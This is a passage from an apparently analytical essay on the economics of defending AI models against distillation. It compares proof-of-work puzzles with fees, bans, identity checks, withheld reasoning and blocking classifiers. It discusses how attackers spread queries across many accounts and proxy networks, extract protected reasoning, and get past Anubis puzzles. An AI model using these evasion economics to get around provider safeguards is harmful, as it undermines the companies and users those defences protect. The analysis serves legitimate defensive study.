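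The provider would also have to trust hardware in the attacker's possession. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that it defeats the latest enclave protections of all three chipmakers. The attack requires physical access to the computer, but an attacker who has to prove his own waiting time may well own it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors among the platforms covered by the research.

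Forgery is also cheap compared with the campaigns described earlier. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers behind WireTap, a related attack, used less than $1,000 of equipment to obtain a key for forging Intel's certificates of authenticity. They recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted participants, but an AI provider that sells to the public accepts arbitrary parties as customers.

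Hyperledger archived Sawtooth, the system that Dziedzic and colleagues point to, in February 2024 at its maintainers' request. In April 2025, Intel closed one of its services for checking enclaves, though it offers replacements.

An AI provider can enforce a wait without any of this equipment. A blockchain has no central clock that everyone trusts, but the provider can use its own clock to hold back the answer for ten seconds. Trusted hardware would be useful only for counting how many machines a user has.

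### Storing data during the wait

Fukuda's proof of spacetime tries to make waiting in parallel harder by requiring storage. The user's computer generates a block of hashed data and saves it for a set time. It then hashes the saved values in pairs and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. The server uses the resulting Merkle tree to check the stored data. Every user must store the same amount of data, but the wait gets longer as suspicion rises. Fukuda measures suspicion by privacy leakage, as the calibrated scheme does.

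Fukuda compared the two methods by sending 5,000 queries to a CIFAR10 classifier from one desktop computer:

| Who is asking | Time with proof of work | Time with proof of spacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 13.3 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Knockoff | 83.2 hours | 100.3 hours |
| CopyCat | 103.9 hours | 99.6 hours |

The attackers' average time rose by 7%, but only because Knockoff took 20% longer; CopyCat took 4% less time. At Fukuda's electricity price, Knockoff's cost fell from 290 yen to 262 and CopyCat's from 357 yen to 252. Fukuda counts the lower electricity use as a benefit, which it is for the environment, but it also lowers the attacker's bill.

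According to Fukuda, the storage requirement prevents attackers from using several accounts in parallel. The experiment didn't test this claim, and it is doubtful because Fukuda also found that storage costs are negligible compared with electricity costs. If each wait required a gigabyte for 72 seconds, the average time per query for the two attackers, then collecting 16.4 million answers in 90 days would take about 152 gigabytes, because about 152 waits would be in progress at any time. That fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. At the paper's storage price, the whole campaign would cost about 300 yen, or $2, plus the cost of the initial hashing for each answer.

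Fukuda suggests keeping the data in main memory instead, where space costs more. The attacker would then need a large server or several smaller ones, but he could rent them. The provider would have to demand so much memory per wait to make parallel waiting hard for him that ordinary customers might not have enough.

### What a new account resets

Calibrated proof of work also depends on accounts, because its running total of leakage works only if the provider knows which queries come from the same person. A new account starts with no accumulated leakage, so its first puzzles are easy.

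The reset is especially valuable because the function is exponential. With the published setting, *f*(*x*) = 1.0075^*x*, a difference of 930 units from the baseline gives a value of about 1,040. If ten accounts share that excess equally, each is 93 units from the baseline and the value is about 2, so the next puzzle takes about 1/520 of the time. An attacker with realistic queries doesn't need this saving, because a single account stays close to the baseline.

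Dziedzic and colleagues reply that an attacker with many accounts still has to solve the puzzles for each one, but those are the easy puzzles from the beginning of each account's history. Their second reply is more promising. The provider could set the difficulty from the leakage of each query alone, without a running total, so it wouldn't matter how the attacker divided his queries among accounts. They left implementing and testing this "stateless" version for future work.

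Dropping the history removes much of what separates attackers from ordinary users. The table compares Knockoff with an ordinary user who sent the same number of queries in tests of Dziedzic and colleagues' original scheme.

| Victim | Queries each | Knockoff's average leakage per query, relative to the ordinary user | Knockoff's total time with puzzles, relative to the ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|
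| MNIST | 10,000 | 2.1 times | 254 times |
| SVHN | 24,000 | 2.0 times | 39 times |
| CIFAR10 | 9,000 | 1.2 times | 131 times |

DataFree, which sends synthetic pictures, leaks 1.3 to 2.7 times as much per query as the ordinary user. So the original scheme produced very large differences in time by adding up fairly small differences between single queries.

A long history also reduces the effect of chance. An ordinary customer sometimes sends an ambiguous picture that leaks as much as an attacker's. If leakage varies independently from one query to the next, the gap between the two users' expected totals grows in proportion to the number of queries *n*, while the random variation in each total grows only as √*n*. A small average gap that may be invisible after one query can therefore be clear after 9,000.

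On CIFAR10, Knockoff's average query leaks 0.49 units more than an ordinary one. With the published setting, that difference increases the work for a single query by 0.4%. For it to increase the work a hundredfold, the provider would have to raise *a* from 1.0075 to about 11,000. An ordinary query that leaked one unit more than average would then take about 11,000 times as long. The averages don't rule out a better function, since some of an attacker's queries may leak extremely large amounts, but a provider would have to test it on individual queries from real customers.

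Dziedzic and colleagues also mention basing puzzle difficulty on the total leakage from all users. New accounts couldn't reset that total, but every customer would get harder puzzles while somebody else was copying the model.

### When a forced wait holds an attacker back

Suppose the provider measures waiting time with its own clock and lets each account wait for only one answer at a time. An attacker with *A* accounts then needs *N* × *d* / *A* seconds, where *d* is now the length of the wait. The number of machines no longer matters. The wait outlasts the useful life of the copy only if

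*A* < *N* × *d* / *L*

With *L* = 90 days, the attacker needs at least the following number of accounts to finish in time:

| Wait for each answer | Accounts for 16.4 million answers | Accounts for 5,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 22 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 1,266 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 7,593 | 3 |

An attacker with 24,000 active accounts, about the number in Anthropic's first accusation, would finish in time unless each answer took more than three hours. At the peak that Anthropic reports for Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so the average account sent at most about one request every 100 seconds. If the requests were spread evenly over the day, a forced wait of 90 seconds per request would not have slowed the campaign.

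The attacker needs *N* × *d* / *L* accounts. If he can buy them freely, and keeping one for the period *L* costs *c*, the wait adds *c* × *d* / *L* to the cost of each answer. For a hypothetical account at $20 a month, or $60 for the 90 days, a ten-second wait adds less than a hundredth of a cent. To add 8 cents, the provider would have to make everyone wait nearly three hours for each answer.

A forced wait can therefore stop a well-funded attacker only if accounts are scarce, for example because the provider ties each one to a verified identity. But if each account must wait ten minutes per answer, one answer at a time, it can get at most 144 answers a day. The provider could set that limit directly instead, and a customer with a single question would get the answer at once.

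## How much work ordinary users can bear

A provider can always respond to an attacker's faster hardware, extra machines and extra accounts with a harder puzzle. But its customers have to solve that puzzle too, and if it takes them too long, they will switch to another provider. The puzzle therefore has to require enough work to deter the attacker, but no more than customers will tolerate. If deterring the attacker takes more work than customers will tolerate, no level of difficulty can meet both conditions.

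The important quantity is the *headroom*, the ratio of the usage the provider must stop to an ordinary user's usage. Password checking has plenty. Websites deliberately use slow functions to check passwords, and the commenter tptacek, discussing flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, explains that this makes sense because attackers guess millions of wrong passwords for each right one. A person logging in needs only one check, so a delay that nobody notices at login can make guessing hopeless. Someone copying a model wastes far less effort, because he can use most of the answers he pays for.

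### The email calculation of 2004

Email leaves much less room for added work. Laurie and Clayton concluded that puzzles would obstruct many legitimate senders. They estimated that people sent about 25 billion legitimate messages a day from about 260 million computers, or roughly 100 per computer. Some 40% were mailing-list messages, for which a separate puzzle per recipient would be impractical. Excluding these left an average of 60 messages a day per computer.

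They then worked out the daily cost of running a spammer's computer. A $500 machine that lasted 1,000 days cost 50 cents a day, electricity cost 25 cents, and the internet connection cost at most another 25, for a total of $1. If the spammer charged clients 0.005 cents a message, the machine broke even at 20,000 messages a day. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per message would limit the machine to that many.

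Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents a message, however, and Laurie and Clayton thought puzzles could push the price back up to that level. About three recipients in 100,000 bought something, so an advertiser would spend $33 on each sale. A seller of mortgage leads could afford that, because each lead was worth $50. Laurie and Clayton also allowed the spammer a wage of $1 a day per machine, on top of $1 in running costs. To earn that $2, a machine must send 2,000 messages a day, and a puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds limits it to that number. This setting is lenient, because a spammer who only wanted to cover running costs would break even at 1,000 messages.

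A spammer who hijacks other people's computers doesn't pay for them, so Laurie and Clayton did a second calculation based on how much work the computers could do. They assumed that spammers controlled a million machines. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email meant limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each message needed a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve.

| | Spammers buy their machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
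|---|---|---|
| Messages to allow per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Work per message | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Ratio to ordinary use (60 a day) | 33 | 4 |
| Headroom after allowing for slow computers | 8 | 4 |
| Legitimate senders over the limit, by day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Legitimate senders over the limit, by hour | 5% | 13% |

Laurie and Clayton allowed for slow computers with a factor of four, the smallest gap between the slowest and fastest machines that anyone had achieved with memory-hard puzzles. They did so because spammers would buy fast machines, while other people would use what they had. They made no such allowance for hijacked machines, which would be a mix of fast and slow.

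The last two rows come from a large British internet provider's logs of about 50,000 customers on one weekday. Most customers were well below the limits, with 93.5% sending fewer than 60 messages, but a few sent far more than the average. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the daily limits come to 83 and about 11 messages an hour. The hourly limits affected more people because a spammer's machine runs day and night, whereas many customers turn on their computers shortly before sending mail.

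These figures are from the paper's corrected version, which fixed an arithmetic error in the first version. Laurie and Clayton concluded that puzzles would need a gap of "many orders of magnitude" between what legitimate senders do and what spammers can do.

The hourly problem is worse for an AI model than for email. An email can go out a few minutes late while its sender does something else, but someone who queries a model is usually waiting for the answer. Users also cannot have their computers solve puzzles in advance overnight, because the server issues a new challenge with each query.

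### Charging some people more than others

In a mailing-list reply to Laurie and Clayton, Back (2004) suggested requiring a puzzle only for a sender's first email to each recipient. He had no figures but presumed that much email passes between people who already correspond, so senders could bear more work for each first email. He thought 15 seconds would be "not very noticeable", but 15 minutes would be noticeable and an hour and a half definitely so.

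The recipient would also have to accept the introduction, for example by replying. Otherwise, a spammer could solve one puzzle and then send mail freely. Back conceded that online shops were a problem for the whole approach because they constantly write to new customers. Laurie (2004) answered that he and Clayton had wanted to assess proof of work alone. He said refinements like Back's might change the calculations but would also "introduce lots of complications".

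An AI provider could try the same idea by requiring one hard puzzle for each new account. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first accusation averaged about 670 exchanges each. Deterring an attacker with a limit of $5.6 million requires adding 8 cents to each exchange, so each puzzle would have to take about $53 of computing. At 4 cents per core-hour, which is between Amazon's spot and list prices, that is about 1,300 core-hours, or a week of continuous work for an eight-core laptop. The attacker could then reduce the cost per answer by using fewer accounts more heavily.

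Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accepted Laurie and Clayton's estimates but made the amount of work depend on the sender's reputation. In their example, a new sender must solve a 350-second puzzle for each message. After 14 messages without detected spam, the puzzles take 10 seconds. If a spam filter later detects spam, the next 14 messages require 350 seconds each. Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate messages. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message, and legitimate senders spent 52.

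Legitimate senders do an average of 52 seconds of work, far more than 10 seconds, because each false alarm affects 14 messages. A 1% error rate therefore affects about 13% of their messages. The average is also longer than the 43.2 seconds that Laurie and Clayton's first calculation would have required from everyone, although spammers now do nearly seven times as much work as legitimate senders.

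In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, Liu describes the method as price discrimination, or charging different customers different prices. Making newcomers do the most work was reasonable for email, because by one security company's count more than 95% of messages from previously unseen addresses were malicious. But an AI company is trying to win newcomers as customers, and with these settings their first 14 answers would take 82 minutes of puzzles.

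The amount of work can also depend on the message instead of its sender. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring an hour of work for every message that a spam filter considers suspicious and none for the rest. If the filter is right 99.9% of the time, legitimate senders average 3.6 seconds of work per message and spammers about 1,000 times as much. If it is right 95% of the time, the ratio falls to about 20.

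Gardner-Stephen argues for puzzles over rejecting suspicious mail because mistakes do less harm. A legitimate message that the filter flags can still get through after an hour's work. Although the average is 3.6 seconds of work per message, 999 messages in 1,000 need none and the other takes an hour. A spammer who receives a puzzle also learns that the filter has flagged his message, so he can keep changing the text until no puzzle appears. Gardner-Stephen recommends a single level of difficulty instead of a graduated scale to limit what spammers learn.

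Calibrated proof of work follows the same approach, using the estimate of privacy leakage instead of the spam filter. It kept an ordinary user's total time below twice the original, but an attacker with realistic pictures did hardly more work than that user, because their leakage estimates were too similar to distinguish them.

Spam filters have an advantage here, because recipients eventually see the messages and can report the filter's mistakes, whereas someone training a copy on a model's answers has no reason to report it. The 2022 tests also used simulated customers, so they could not have shown whether the scheme would be unbearable for a minority of real ones, like the heavy senders in the British logs.

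### Why Anubis worked at first

Anubis was a large practical test of puzzles. Xe Iaso released the program in January 2025 after Amazon's web crawler overloaded Iaso's server. In a report summarised by Slashdot, Iaso said the crawlers were hard to ban because they misidentified their software and connected through home internet addresses. According to early figures in the same report from GNOME, which develops desktop software for Linux, only about 3.2% of requests got past Anubis.

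The amount of computation Anubis requires doesn't explain this success. Ormandy wrote a short C program that solved a real Anubis puzzle in 17 milliseconds, and he estimated that a crawler's computing bill would stay under one cent a month until several million sites used it.

Iaso's original post, *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, gives a better explanation. The most common scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) could not run JavaScript, so they could not attempt the puzzle. Anubis deliberately admits any scraper that solves the puzzle, because such a scraper is "functionally a browser".

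In *My responses to The Register* (August 2025), Iaso wrote that Anubis forces operators to rebuild their scrapers around headless browsers, which are real browsers running without a window. These need more hardware than a program that only downloads pages, so the scrapers "have to spend more money to do the same work", even when a site turns off the proof of work. Iaso also reported that one project's server load fell so sharply after it installed Anubis that the staff thought they had taken the site offline.

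This kind of obstacle works only until someone writes software to get past it. The same month, Codeberg, a non-profit site that hosts open-source code, reported that AI crawlers could now solve Anubis's puzzles, though it said Anubis had protected the site reliably for many months. Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN had hesitated to install such a system because he expected scrapers to add code to solve the puzzles once the puzzles got in their way.

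### What happened at kernel.org

Ryabitsev (2026), the administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, reports in *Creepy crawlies* that bots at first gave up immediately on puzzles with four hexadecimal zeros (16 bits). A few months later they were solving them. He raised the difficulty to five zeros (20 bits), and after a few more months the bots were solving those too.

By August 2026, the site was receiving about six million requests a day for individual changes to the code. Anubis still stopped 66% of them, but 33% came with a solution to its challenge. Ryabitsev couldn't say for certain which of these were from bots, but he estimated, with generous assumptions, that legitimate requests were about 2% of the traffic. Of the site's 90 processor cores, 14 to 16 did nothing but prepare pages for scrapers.

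Solving the puzzles probably cost the scrapers little, although Ryabitsev concluded that his data must be worth "a ton of cycles" to them. If each of the two million successful requests needed its own 20-bit puzzle, the scrapers would have to compute about 2.1 trillion hashes a day. A fast program running on one thread of a desktop processor, at 89 million hashes a second, could do that in six and a half hours for about 26 cents. Kernel.org's servers used around 360 core-hours a day on the scrapers' pages, so the scrapers could make the site do more than 50 times as much computing as they did themselves.

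The scrapers would need more computing power if they solved the puzzles in ordinary browsers. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, assumes that JavaScript computes half a million hashes a second. At that speed, the two million puzzles would take about 1,200 core-hours and cost $47 a day. That might matter to a hobbyist, but an AI company would not notice it. Using each solution for several requests would reduce the cost further.

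Ryabitsev could have raised the difficulty again, but only as far as his visitors would tolerate. With five zeros, a phone took a few seconds to get through and became uncomfortably warm. Posting on social media as Ryabitsev-Prime, he wrote that six zeros would make the site usable "only to extremely patient people". One person replied that a ThinkPad laptop had once needed more than three minutes. A sixth zero would have multiplied everyone's work by 16 but raised the fast solver's daily bill only from 26 cents to about $4.

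Zakaria estimates that a native program solves a five-zero puzzle in 20 milliseconds, while a person using a browser waits 5 to 15 seconds, including page loading. Zakaria calls this wait a "regressive tax" because it burdens people with weak devices most. The puzzle also excludes anyone whose software can't run JavaScript, such as a text browser or news reader. Ten million puzzles a day, at two seconds each, would add up to about 230 person-years of waiting every year. Zakaria had an AI model write a program that gets past Anubis, so people who use such a tool can skip the wait.

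Some bots got through without solving a challenge. In August 2026, Magnus Viernickel, who helps run the code-hosting server for a Haskell compiler, found a flood of requests from a program called Lightpanda. Anubis was supposed to block it but checked for "LightPanda", with a capital P. In about a day, the requests came from 1.4 million network addresses in 225 countries and territories. Many belonged to home internet providers, which Viernickel took as a sign of botnets. An address is not necessarily a separate computer, but the number makes Laurie and Clayton's assumption of a million hijacked machines look reasonable.

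Anubis remains in use, and its developers released a new version in October 2026. They describe the puzzle as a placeholder until they can recognise headless browsers by small technical differences, such as how the browsers draw fonts. They too want to give the puzzle only to suspected bots instead of to everyone. Kernel.org is meanwhile switching off features that take a lot of computing power to run, at least for anonymous visitors.

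### Tor's puzzles for overloaded sites

Tor is a network that conceals who is visiting which website. Since August 2023, its software has offered puzzles as a defence against floods of requests to onion services, which are sites reachable only through Tor. Onion services don't receive their visitors' network addresses, so they can't stop a flood by banning the addresses it comes from.

The Tor Project's defence stays inactive until requests arrive faster than the service can handle them. Visitors' software then attaches a solved puzzle to each request, and the service handles the requests with the most work first. The suggested amount of work rises if the queue keeps growing and falls again when the flood ends. When the Tor Project introduced the system, it expected the first puzzles to take 5 to 30 milliseconds and the hardest about a minute. The puzzle, Equi-X, is related to Equihash and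 suits ordinary processors.

This design leaves a wider margin between the work visitors can bear and the work that deters an attacker, because the attacker has to work fast. To keep a site blocked, he must continuously submit solutions that took more work than the visitors' did, perhaps thousands a minute, while a visitor needs only one. During an attack, though, everyone has to do more work, and visitors with slow phones fall to the back of the queue.

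A company can copy a model without crowding out other users by collecting answers at a rate the provider's servers comfortably handle. An AI company that serves millions of people might never notice the strain of an extra 640,000 requests a day, in which case Tor's defence would stay off. If the provider left it on permanently, customers would have to do the extra work for as long as the copying continued, which could be months.

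### The same calculation for a language model

To double an attacker's bill with a computational puzzle, a language model provider would have to make ordinary customers do about 4 to 9 core-hours of work for each answer. At an average price of $15 per million tokens, an exchange of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens costs about 15 to 38 cents. The puzzle must add the same amount in computing costs, calculated here at 4 cents per core-hour.

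Suppose a perfect memory-hard puzzle gives the attacker's cores no advantage over a customer's, and the customer's software uses all eight cores of a laptop. Each answer then takes the laptop 28 to 71 minutes. If the processor draws 20 watts, a 50-watt-hour battery lasts for two to five answers. A phone whose eight cores are a quarter as fast takes roughly two to five hours per answer. With an ordinary hash puzzle, which graphics cards solve very cheaply, even the lower amount of 15 cents would take a recent laptop's browser more than three weeks.

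Doubling the bill would not stop a large company. The 16.4 million exchanges would cost $4.9 million to $12.5 million instead of $2.5 million to $6.2 million, which is still well below the limit of an attacker willing to pay $20 million.

The table starts instead from how long a customer will wait. It uses the three waiting times that Back considered and a fourth of one second, and again assumes a perfect memory-hard puzzle and an eight-core laptop.

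| Wait the customer accepts for each answer | Cost to the attacker per answer | Increase in the attacker's bill | Cost of 16.4 million puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.009 cents | 0.02% to 0.06% | $1,500 |
| 15 seconds | 0.13 cents | 0.4% to 0.9% | $22,000 |
| 15 minutes | 8 cents | 21% to 53% | $1.3 million |
| 1.5 hours | 48 cents | 126% to 320% | $7.9 million |

Fifteen seconds was a generous allowance for an email, which could be sent in the background. Someone chatting with a model would notice that delay at every turn, and a coding agent that makes 50 requests in a row would need an extra 12 and a half minutes. Yet the delay adds less than 1% to the attacker's bill. In the running example, the shortest wait that would deter any attacker is 15 minutes, which costs 8 cents per request and is just enough to stop the attacker with a limit of $5.6 million.

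Laurie and Clayton's measure of headroom leads to a similar conclusion. If each puzzle costs 8 cents, an eight-core laptop running around the clock can earn 96 answers a day. For a customer who sends 20 requests a day, the headroom is about 5, close to the values of 4 and 8 that made puzzles unworkable for email. Each puzzle must cost 96 cents to deter the attacker with $20 million, and the laptop can then earn only 8 answers a day. At $5.84, the amount that deters the attacker with $100 million, the laptop can earn only one answer every 18 hours. In both cases the headroom is below 1, so the customer can't get the 20 answers he needs.

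Businesses are in the same position as Back's online shops. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day to sort its customers' letters would need between 1,600 and 4,000 cores running constantly to solve puzzles of 4 to 9 core-hours. Smaller requests would help only if the provider could scale the puzzles to the fee without also letting attackers collect short answers with little computation.

The provider could reserve the hard puzzles for suspicious requests, as Gardner-Stephen proposed. To double the attacker's bill while keeping an ordinary customer's average wait at 15 seconds, it would have to catch all the attacker's requests and wrongly flag at most 0.9% of ordinary requests at the lower fee, or 0.4% at the higher one. A customer who sends 100 requests a day would still face about six 28-minute waits a week at the lower fee, or two or three 71-minute waits at the higher one.

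Counting each account's requests won't provide that accuracy. In the spring campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the average account made only about 26 exchanges a day. A programmer working with a coding agent can exceed that in a morning.

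## Fees, identity checks, bans and altered answers compared with puzzles

A puzzle that costs an attacker 8 cents to solve occupies a customer's eight-core laptop for 15 minutes, even when the attacker's hardware is no better than the customer's. If the provider instead charged 8 cents more for the model's answer, the attacker would lose the same amount and the customer wouldn't have to wait.

### Charging money instead of work

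A surcharge on each answer adds to the attacker's bill exactly as the puzzle cost *w* does, so the thresholds for the 16.4 million answers (8 cents, 96 cents and $5.84, depending on what the attacker would pay) also apply to surcharges.

A fee that costs an attacker as much as a puzzle is easier on other users. A one-cent fee is one cent on any device, but a hash puzzle that costs one cent to solve on a rented graphics card takes 38 hours in a recent laptop's browser. The provider also keeps the fee. Eight cents on each of 16.4 million answers comes to $1.3 million, which the provider could use to lower its other prices, whereas the same sum spent on puzzles would go to electricity and rented machines. A criminal with a botnet can solve puzzles on other people's computers but still has to pay a fee, perhaps with a stolen card.

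A flat fee charges customers as much per request as attackers, though. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would pay an extra $48 a month at 8 cents per request and about $3,500 a month at $5.84. A company with 10,000 requests a day would pay $800 a day even at the lowest threshold. Most customers would switch to a competitor at fees far too low to deter the attacker with $100 million.

Dziedzic and colleagues also suggest pricing queries by how much they leak. This would rely on the same leakage measure as the calibrated puzzle and would miss the same attackers, since an attacker using MixMatch would pay almost the same as an ordinary user. If the price were proportional to leakage, splitting queries across accounts wouldn't reduce the total. But Knockoff's queries leaked only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as ordinary ones, so they would cost at most about twice as much. To charge a Knockoff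 attacker a hundred times more, the provider would have to raise the price steeply with each account's cumulative leakage, and the attacker could then save money by opening new accounts.

Flat-rate subscribers pay no fee per answer up to their plan's limit, which is why attackers buy subscriptions in bulk.

A provider that already sells its answers gains almost nothing from a puzzle its customers would tolerate. At 4 cents per core-hour, ten core-seconds of work add about 0.011 cents to an answer that costs 26 cents. Raising the price by 0.04% would cost the attacker about as much without draining customers' batteries. Puzzles make more sense where the provider can't charge, either because access is free or because users want to stay anonymous and a payment would usually identify them. Even there, they offer little protection. Ten-second puzzles for 5,000 answers would cost the attacker about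 56 cents. That wouldn't protect an ability worth copying, though it might slow down a hobbyist's script or a flood of automated requests from one machine.

### Making accounts scarce

Computing power can't directly replace an account that the provider accepts. Bans and identity checks exploit this, and government agencies favour them. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies take three immediate actions:

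1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for example by watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance.
2. Subtly alter the answers to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from them.
3. Share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, to reveal campaigns that no single company sees whole.

None of these makes users do computational work.

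The effect of a ban depends on how many answers the attacker gets first. If the provider closes each account after *m* answers and a replacement costs *c*, bans add *c*/*m* to the cost of an answer. Identity checks raise *c*, and faster detection lowers *m*. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic shut some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack. At the peak rate that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the average account would collect about 70 answers in that time. If a replacement account cost a hypothetical $20, bans would add 28 cents an answer, more than enough to deter the attacker with $5.6 million. A replacement would have to cost about $69 to deter the attacker with $20 million, and about $417 to deter the one with $100 million.

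Slow accounts are much cheaper for the attacker. In the spring campaign, the average account collected about 1,150 answers, so a $20 account would add less than 2 cents to the cost of each answer. An attacker who wants only 5,000 answers would need about 70 accounts, costing $1,400, even if each lasted just two hours.

Anthropic admits that new accounts replace the ones it bans. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The company has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that attackers exploited most. Lambert, who doubts that distillation was crucial to the Chinese models, thinks it may be impossible to close off access this widely distributed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more hopeful and told reporters in July that technology offered a way to solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman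 says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose significantly over the summer, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). The increase could mean better detection, but attackers might also be opening accounts faster.

Bans and account limits can also affect honest users. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a wave of complaints on 8 November that OpenAI had closed users' accounts. Many came from people who had shared accounts or resold access, but some said they had used only their own, in one case a free account for reading papers. OpenAI had not commented, so the cause is uncertain. The report also mentions a security researcher whose account OpenAI had earlier closed by mistake and restored 11 days later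 with an apology. Around the start of November, OpenAI also began limiting how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card. Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

Identity checks, unlike puzzles, can also create legal risk for an attacker who lies to pass them. LawAI, a research institute, considers a trade-secret claim over distillation very unlikely to succeed under current US law and warns against treating every breach of a provider's terms as theft. But using false identities or credentials could support a civil or criminal claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

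Suppose a company saw a 5% chance of losing $100 million to lawsuits or sanctions. The expected loss of $5 million would deter it as much as a puzzle costing 30 cents for each of the 16.4 million answers. A larger budget wouldn't remove this risk, and a large company might have more to lose. But a US court may have little chance of collecting anything from a company abroad, and sanctions would depend on politics. Semafor reports that US officials had threatened to impose them after pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic.

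### Withholding the reasoning

Modern language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are useful for training another model, so Anthropic and OpenAI both show customers less than the full text. Each answer is then less useful for training a copy, which raises the number of answers needed, *N*, and lowers the value of the copy, *V*.

Anthropic compared student models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with students trained on summaries of it. According to 许, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, was 80.4% with the full reasoning and 71.8% with summaries. Webindia123 reports that OpenAI found a similar result on cybersecurity tests, where students trained on exact reasoning generally did better than those trained on summaries. A copy made without the full reasoning is therefore worse but still quite capable,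 although part of each score would come from what the student had already learned.

Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that "early evidence suggests" its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Because the figure refers to reasoning, it doesn't show that distillers collect 90% fewer final answers.

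For an attacker who needs the reasoning, a reduction of this size could matter more than any tolerable puzzle. At the spring campaign's average rate, collecting 16.4 million exchanges takes 26 days. If only a tenth of them still yielded usable reasoning, collecting the same amount would take 256 days, which exceeds the assumed useful life of 90 days. At the later peak rate it would take 55 days, which is within that limit. If only a hundredth yielded usable reasoning, it would take about a year and a half even at the peak rate.

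On 30 September, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had disrupted a campaign of this type, a coordinated attempt to extract protected reasoning. It dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence for this.

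OpenAI's later post, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, appeared on 20 November. Webindia123 reports the results of the company's internal tests, in which automated attackers tried to extract reasoning from two models and adapted their methods as they went.

| What the attacks sought | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54% succeeded | 0.2% succeeded |
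| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% succeeded | 0.9% succeeded |

If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would need about 500 attempts for each piece of reasoning, instead of two. But these figures are averages over many attacks. An attacker who finds one that works can repeat it until the provider notices, so the real increase in *N* may be much smaller.

### What the restrictions cost developers

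Anthropic's changes affect companies that build their own software on Claude. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the interface now limits how developers can alter earlier parts of an ongoing conversation. Some legitimate programs do this to shorten long conversations or change the tools available to the model, and these programs may need rewriting. A developer can instead let the interface discard the affected reasoning, but the model may then produce significantly more tokens, which the developer pays for.

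The limits apply to everyone who uses Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but for Claude Fable 5.1 and three other models they apply only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts. People who use Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything.

Withholding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to supervise the model. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for these tokens and need them in order to follow what an autonomous program is doing. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but says it is often where problems first show. Without it, a faulty program may run longer before anyone stops it.

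Defences also cost the provider money. According to 许, Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At the average of $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, each trillion is worth $15 million. Anthropic acknowledges that a provider has an incentive to do nothing, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

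### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that detect and block attempts to extract the reasoning. 许 reports that the classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests and that accounts which keep trying get tighter usage limits. On 24 September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

Blocking requests but still charging for them works as a fee that falls mostly on the attacker. If a provider blocks a share *b* of someone's requests and charges the full price *p* for every request, each answer costs *p*/(1 − *b*). At 26 cents a request, a customer with 0.1% of requests blocked pays 26.03 cents per answer, while an attacker pays $2.60 with 90% blocked and $26 with 99% blocked. The table shows the share of requests the provider would have to block to deter each attacker from collecting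 16.4 million answers.

| Most the attacker would pay | Most he can pay per answer | Share of requests to block |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | 34 cents | 24% |
| $20 million | $1.22 | 79% |
| $100 million | $6.10 | 96% |

The true shares would be higher if blocked requests cost less than successful ones, which may be the case when the model stops before writing an answer.

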